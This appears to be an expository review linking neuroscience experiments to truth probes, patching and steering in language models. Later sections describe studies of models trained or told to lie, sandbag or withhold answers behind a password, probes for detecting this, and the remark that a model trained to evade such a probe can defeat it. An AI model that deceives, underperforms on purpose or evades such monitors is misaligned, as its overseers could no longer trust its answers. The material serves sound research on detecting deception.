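In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that Katz and colleagues had silenced too little of LIP and that other neurons had taken over. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue on one side of the brain in four monkeys. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the opposite side less often than before.

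This bias faded almost completely within 500 trials, although the silenced neurons had not recovered. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that unaffected areas compensated for the loss, and that "causation does not imply necessity". Their result does not fully reverse the earlier one, because the effect on sensitivity was inconsistent across monkeys, whereas sensitivity fell sharply when Katz and colleagues silenced MT.

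A language model's weights don't change between prompts, so it cannot learn to compensate over hundreds of trials, but it can compensate within a single run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which an ablation fails to change a model's behaviour because redundant pathways make up for the loss. Suppose either of two signals is enough to make the model answer "True". Removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that the model uses neither.

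Removing both together would reveal the redundancy, if the researcher knows where both are. Otherwise, they can look for signs of compensation by checking whether later layers' contributions change after the ablation. Ablating the direction at every later layer and token position also helps, so that the model can't restore the signal from elsewhere.

### When steering works but the model does not use the direction

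Stimulation can also change a decision through a route the brain does not normally use. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP slightly biased monkeys' choices. Katz and colleagues point out that the current can activate other areas connected to LIP, so the bias need not mean that the decision normally depends on LIP.

Steering a model with a large $\alpha$ carries a similar risk, because it can produce activations that no real statement would. Newsome and colleagues avoided this problem of scale by expressing their current as a percentage of dots. For a truth direction, the natural unit is the average gap between true and false statements:

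$$k = \frac{\alpha}{\hat u \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)}.$$

When $k = 1$, the push moves an average false statement to the average true statement's position along the direction. An effect at that strength is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction than one that appears only at $k = 10$.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can change the answer through a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but normally plays no part in the behaviour. This can happen even though patching seems safer because it copies a value from a real run. A small invented model shows how.

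The model's activations have three entries. The first, $x_1$, is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second, $x_2$, is always 0 in normal use. The third, $x_3$, is also $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. The model answers "True" if $3x_2 + x_3 > 0$, so $x_3$ normally determines the answer. A true statement has the activation $(1, 0, 1)$ and a false one has $(-1, 0, -1)$, and the model answers correctly in both cases.

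Now patch from the true statement into the false one along $\hat u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$. The two activations differ by $(2, 0, 2)$, so the value to transfer is $\hat u \cdot (2, 0, 2) = \sqrt 2$, and

$$h' = (-1, 0, -1) + \sqrt 2\,\hat u = (0, 1, -1).$$

Since $3 \times 1 - 1 = 2$, the model now answers "True". The patch did not change the third entry, on which the answer normally depends. It added half of a difference in the first entry, which does not affect the answer, to the second entry, which is normally inactive.

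Ablating the same direction is just as misleading. It turns the true statement's activation into $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, which gives $-0.5$ and the answer "False", and the false statement's into $(-0.5, 0.5, -1)$, which gives "True". A researcher could find that the direction classifies statements perfectly as a probe, that patching it transfers the answer and that ablating it reverses the answer, and still be wrong to conclude that the model uses it.

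Patching each entry separately reveals the illusion. Patching only the first leaves the answer at "False" because later layers ignore that entry, and patching only the second changes nothing because its value is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues argue that researchers need further evidence before attributing an effect to the patched direction, though they do not conclude that patching is unsuitable for interpretability.

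A difference-of-means probe would not find this direction, since the second entry has the same average for true and false statements. The danger is greater when researchers search directly for directions that change the output, because the search can select any direction that does so, by whatever route. *The Confidence Manifold* uses a related search method to argue that the causal signal for correctness occupies at most five dimensions. It avoids this danger only because it applies the search to saved activations and tests whether swaps change a classifier's predictions, so the result does not show how many dimensions the model itself uses.

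### Changing the judgement or the answer

Even a direction that the model uses may encode the answer it is about to give, especially near the output. Ablating or steering that direction would then reliably change the model's answers without affecting any earlier judgement about the statement.

In the most successful intervention on Minerva-7B, ablating the false name's direction stopped the model from producing that name, and in 11 cases the model produced the correct one instead. So the correct name was available as an alternative, but the intervention may have affected only the competition between names at the end of the computation.

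Newsome and colleagues faced the same ambiguity, because their current might have pushed the monkey's eyes towards one target without changing what it saw. But the targets' positions varied widely from site to site and had no consistent relation to a direction of motion. The current still biased the monkey's choices towards the target for the neurons' preferred direction at 29 of the 30 sites with a significant effect, so an influence on eye movements is unlikely to explain the result.

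A researcher can separate the model's judgment of truth from the word it outputs in a similar way, by reversing some of the questions. Suppose steering along a truth direction makes the model answer "yes" to "Is this statement true?" If the direction promotes the word "yes", the same steering should also produce "yes" in answer to "Is this statement false?" If it makes the model judge the statement true, the answer to the second question should become "no".

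## From a used signal to a representation of truth

Suppose a truth probe has passed every test so far: it works on new datasets, no known confound explains its success, and steering along its direction changes the model's answers as a change in judgement would, even when the question is reversed. The signal may still affect the output without serving as a truth value. It also matters what "truth" means here, since it may refer to the facts or to the model's own view of them.

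### What use leaves open

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, but no process in the tree uses them to work out how old it is. Ritchie and colleagues require a representation to play its role in the system because of the information it carries, which excludes some signals that would pass an ablation test. For example, a direction might separate true statements from false ones and also make the model's replies longer. It would pass the test because removing it would change the length of the replies, even though that effect has nothing to do with truth.

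Even a signal with the right kind of effect may have more than one possible content. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". They imagine a brain area that responds the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. If representing something only means carrying information about it, the area represents "face or face-like object" and is never wrong. Its response to a socket counts as an error only if there is some reason to think the area's job is to detect faces.

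A state in a language model that is active for both truths and popular myths raises the same difficulty. It could correctly represent "widely believed", or it could misrepresent the myths as true. Decoding cannot settle which, because the activations are the same either way, but how the model later uses the state might. If the model relies on myths in its calculations and advice just as it relies on facts, the state arguably misrepresents the myths as true. If the state only helps the model predict what people will say, "widely believed" is the better interpretation.

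### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Each criterion comes with a test:

- Information: a probe predicts the property on held-out data.
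- Use: the researcher changes the activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give the same outputs as before. The model's performance should get worse "in an expected way".
- Misrepresentation: the researcher takes an input that the model gets wrong and moves the activation towards the correct label, again leaving other properties alone. The model's performance should improve.

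The phrase "in an expected way" rules out side effects. If an intervention removes information about whether a subject is singular or plural, the model should become unsure whether to continue with "is" or "are". If it switches to "was", its performance also gets worse, but this is not evidence that it was using that information.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

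Truth probes pass the information test easily. The use test is much harder, because the intervention has to leave familiarity, negation and topic unchanged. Harding accepts that if two properties are too closely correlated for any intervention to separate them, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. The misrepresentation test needs statements that the model gets wrong, such as a myth it accepts. Moving the myth's activation to where those of false statements usually fall should make the model reject the myth.

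Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs in the definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps versions of the information and use criteria but leaves out misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider a misrepresentation criterion redundant for truth, since any state that assigns truth values could assign a wrong one. Testing for misrepresentation is still valuable, because it examines the signal where the model is mistaken, while researchers usually choose statements that the model is likely to get right.

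### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, who had earlier shown that truth probes failed on negated statements, ask when a model's internal state is enough like a belief to be usefully called one. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the probe to correctly classify statements whose truth or falsity the model should have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one would ask about chairs in the room before monetary policy. Probes do well on such statements, but so would a probe for any other property that coincides with truth on them.

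Coherence requires the probe's outputs to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. If a probe gives one statement a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8, it must give "both are true" a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. The combination cannot be more probable than its less probable part, and the chance that at least one part is false is at most $0.1 + 0.2$. A probe that detects familiarity might average the two and give 0.85, which is too high. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues fail a simpler test because they reverse on negated statements, but their middle-layer probes pass it.

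Researchers can test whether a probe is coherent without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities a coherent probe assigns to "odd" and "even" must add up to 1. However, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe could also be coherent if it tracked a property other than truth, such as being true in some other possible world.

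Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is a practical demand. A model might track truth differently for every subject, but nobody could then read its beliefs on a subject without labelled examples from that subject. They allow the method to be complicated, such as one that reads simple statements at one layer and combinations of statements at a later one. The ordinary truth probes that Ying and colleagues tested fall short of uniformity, since they barely worked on sycophantic lies.

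The use requirement is that the model draws on the state as one draws on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined tests, it is raining and the model has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should lead to a worse recommendation, such as the newspaper. This is a stricter test than switching an answer from "True" to "False", because the changed belief has to affect a separate decision. The test is difficult to apply because the right effect depends on the model's goal. A model needs accurate beliefs to mislead people as well as to inform them, so the same change of belief could affect its output in opposite ways.

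### When reliable prediction is enough

Some applications don't require any of this. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) argue in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a probe can be useful even if it is no more reliable than other sources of information, as long as its errors differ from theirs.

Suppose a human reviewer and a probe each judge whether a model's answers are correct, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both judge about 64% of the answers correctly and about 4% incorrectly. They therefore agree on 68% of the answers and are wrong on about 6% of those. The other 32% can go to an expert. But if the probe detects the same persuasive wording that misleads the reviewer, they agree on every answer and are still wrong on 20%. Neither calculation depends on whether the probe reads a belief.

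On this view, the researcher has to show only that the probe's error rate is acceptable on the cases where it will be used. That seems right for a filter whose cases resemble the test data. But many researchers want truth probes for cases that nobody can check, such as answers beyond human expertise or kinds of lie that nobody has yet caught. No one can measure the error rate on those cases, so trust in the probe has to be based on knowing what it detects. Herrmann and Levinstein defend their criteria partly on these practical grounds.

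### The facts, the belief and the answer

A truth probe might track what is true, what the model takes to be true or what the model says. For a true statement, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", there are four possible cases:

| The model is | The statement is | The model takes it to be | The model says it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and honest | True | True | True |
| Mistaken and honest | True | False | False |
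| Informed and lying | True | True | False |
| Mistaken and lying | True | False | True |

Each target has only two possible values, so at least two of the three always agree, and no single statement can separate them all. A test set therefore needs statements from at least two of the last three rows. Most truth datasets are designed to stay in the top row, with simple facts and no reason for the model to lie. Studies of deception usually add the third row, which separates the answer from the other two targets but does not separate fact from belief.

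To tell whether a probe tracks the facts or the model's beliefs, researchers need statements about which the model is mistaken. If the model believes a true statement is false, a probe that reads its belief has to label the statement false, which is scored as an error. A perfect belief probe would therefore be exactly as accurate as the model's beliefs. If the model is mistaken about 50 of 500 statements, that is 90%. A probe that scores 98% could be an excellent fact-checker, but it must depart from the model's belief on at least 40 of those 50 statements, so it would not be reading what the model believes. The extra accuracy might come from the wording of the statements, from what the probe learned from its training labels, or from information in the activations that the model does not use.

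Truth probes often score higher than the model's own answers, but a poor prompt or threshold can also cause that. To find out whether a probe departs from the model's beliefs, a researcher would need to measure those beliefs independently.

Economists have a way to do this with people. Someone reports a probability $x$ that a statement is true and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. If the person's real degree of belief is $p$, the expected payment is

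$$p\big[1-(1-x)^2\big] + (1-p)\big[1-x^2\big] = 1 - p + p^2 - (x-p)^2,$$

which is largest when $x = p$, so honesty pays best. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this does not work on a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it if it could. This is one reason they recommend looking inside the model. The nearest substitute is to ask a question in many forms, with no incentive to lie, and keep only the answers that stay the same.

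### Faces people had seen and faces they thought they had seen

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with memory. In 2008, a murder trial in India included evidence from an EEG test that supposedly showed the suspect's brain held knowledge only the culprit could have. A court would want to know what happened to the person, which may differ from what the person remembers.

*Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states* (Rissman, Greely and Wagner, 2010) tested whether fMRI could reveal either. Sixteen people studied 210 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later, they saw 400 faces in the scanner, half of which they had studied. For each face, they pressed one of five buttons to report their memory, from clearly recollecting that they had studied it to being highly confident that it was new. They were correct about 71% of the time.

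A logistic regression decoder could distinguish studied faces that people recognised from new faces that they called new, with an average AUROC of 0.83. But people had judged all these faces correctly, so the decoder could have used either felt recognition or actual exposure. Rissman and colleagues therefore tested for felt recognition using only studied faces or only new ones, and for actual exposure using only faces that people had judged in the same way.

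| The decoder had to distinguish | Among | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged old from judged new | Studied faces | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Judged old from judged new | New faces | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Studied from new | Faces judged old | – | 0.59 |
| Studied from new | Faces judged new | – | 0.51 |

The tests of actual exposure used only low-confidence answers, because people made too few confident mistakes. The right-hand column is therefore the fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller but still clear. Even the 0.59 may overstate how well the decoder detected actual exposure. The score was no longer significantly above chance when the decoder was trained on other people's scans, and Rissman and colleagues suspect that it could reflect slight differences in how familiar the faces felt.

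A second experiment, with seven new people, shows how easily a researcher could have missed this. In half of the scanning runs, the volunteers again judged whether they had seen each face. When Rissman and colleagues ignored those judgements and labelled the faces only as studied or new, the AUROC was 0.71, which on its own looks like successful decoding of a person's past. In the other runs, the volunteers only judged whether each face was male or female, and the AUROC fell to 0.56, which was not significant after correction for two tests. A decoder fitted on the memory runs scored 0.50, or chance, on the male-or-female runs.

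In the male-or-female runs, activity in some visual areas, averaged over many trials, was lower for the studied faces, but the difference was too weak and variable for the decoder to use on single trials. So the experiment does not rule out that the brain keeps a trace of having seen a face that a person fails to recognise.

A truth probe tested on simple statements is in a similar position to the decoder that scored 0.71, because a probe that tracks only the model's beliefs will also score well on them. The analogy is incomplete, because Rissman and colleagues knew what people felt only from the buttons they pressed, and nobody had a reason to lie. Their experiment therefore separates belief from the facts but not from the answers people gave.

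### Models trained to give wrong answers

In language models, researchers have mostly separated the answer from the other two targets. Mallen and colleagues trained eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on twelve tasks, using a separate copy of the model for each task. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems that mentioned Bob, for example, the model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

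They fitted probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob. The model answers Alice's questions correctly, so a probe could fit the training data by learning either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. Ally trials in Jayabahu's game likewise could not separate truth from action. When the model gave Bob's answer instead of the correct one, probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

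Mallen and colleagues, like Garg, report how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling the probe recovers. They measure the gap in AUROC. The ceiling comes from probes fitted on correct answers for Alice's prompts, and the floor from probes fitted on Bob's answers for Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

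The correct answer may have been unusually easy to find in these models. When Mallen and colleagues tried random directions, choosing only which end to call "true", slightly more than half also generalised to the correct answer when the model gave Bob's answer. The training changed the models' weights only slightly, so most of their original knowledge probably survived. The correct answer might be harder to find in a model that learned to mislead over much longer training.

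### A concealed information test for models

Dingeto adapted a forensic method called the Concealed Information Test, which David Lykken described in 1959. An examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime, such as the stolen object, along with plausible alternatives, and checks whether the suspect's body responds more strongly to the true one. The suspect does not have to confess or answer.

The test detects knowledge but not how the person learned it. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes a 2015 fMRI version that used a mock theft. Some volunteers planned and committed the theft, some only planned it, and others learned some of the details in a neutral setting. A decoder could reliably detect whether a person knew the details of the crime, but it could not distinguish the three groups significantly better than chance.

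Dingeto's version gives a language model a multiple-choice question and reads the activation at the last token of each option. Let $K$ be a set of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For question $q$, let $x_q^{\text{right}}$ be the activation for the correct option and $\bar{x}_q^{\text{wrong}}$ the average activation for the others. The probe's direction is

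$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_q^{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_q^{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

On a new question, the option whose activation has the largest dot product with $w$ is the one that the model supposedly recognises.

Dingeto then told eight models from five families to give wrong answers deliberately. The probe recovered the withheld answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions the models could not answer correctly, it scored only 0.28 to 0.40. It also worked on models trained to underperform on purpose, including two built by other researchers, on which it scored 0.93 and 0.90.

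Dingeto's rival probe scored 0.985 by detecting the model's output. The task had only two possible answers, so when the model lied, the correct answer was the one it didn't give. Dingeto therefore used questions with more than two options, fitted probes on trials where the model answered honestly and tested them on trials where it lied. The rival probe fell to chance, but the probe based on the Concealed Information Test still worked.

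Dingeto also ran permutation tests that repeated the search for the best layer on every shuffle:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on unknown questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to deceive | 0.420 | 0.200 | below 0.001 |
| Trained to underperform | 0.891 | 0.360 | below 0.001 |
| Trained to forget the answers | 0.300 | 0.339 | 0.086 |

The 0.420 is low because a few very large activation entries dominated the rest in Gemma 3. Rescaling the entries raised its accuracy to 0.735. For the model trained to forget, a p-value of 0.086 does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone. Dingeto adds two better pieces of evidence. The accuracy was statistically close to that on unknown questions, and a positive control scored 0.751, so the method still worked.

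To test whether Gemma-2-9B uses the probe's direction, Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for 150 random directions. Adding the direction that promotes the option's letter had no effect at the same position, so the probe's direction does more than favour a letter. However, steering failed most of the time, and an ablation experiment did not establish that the model needs the direction.

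The results also support Mallen and colleagues' point about different errors. One of the models, built by other researchers, answered well only when the prompt contained a password. Dingeto tried to distinguish questions where the model withheld the answer from questions it could not answer. A detector based on the probe had an AUROC of 0.89, one based on the model's behaviour had 0.85, and the two combined had 0.93. Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to evade the probe can defeat it.

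These experiments separate the model's knowledge from its answers much better than from the facts. A question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly under honest conditions, so the true answer and the believed answer are the same on every known question. The low scores on unknown questions help somewhat, because a probe that could find the facts without the model's knowledge should have scored higher there.

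A more direct test would use questions that the model gets wrong even when it has no reason to lie, giving the same wrong answer however the question is worded and the options are ordered. A researcher could then tell the model to hide that answer. If the probe detects what the model believes, it should pick the original wrong answer over both the correct answer and the one the model now gives.
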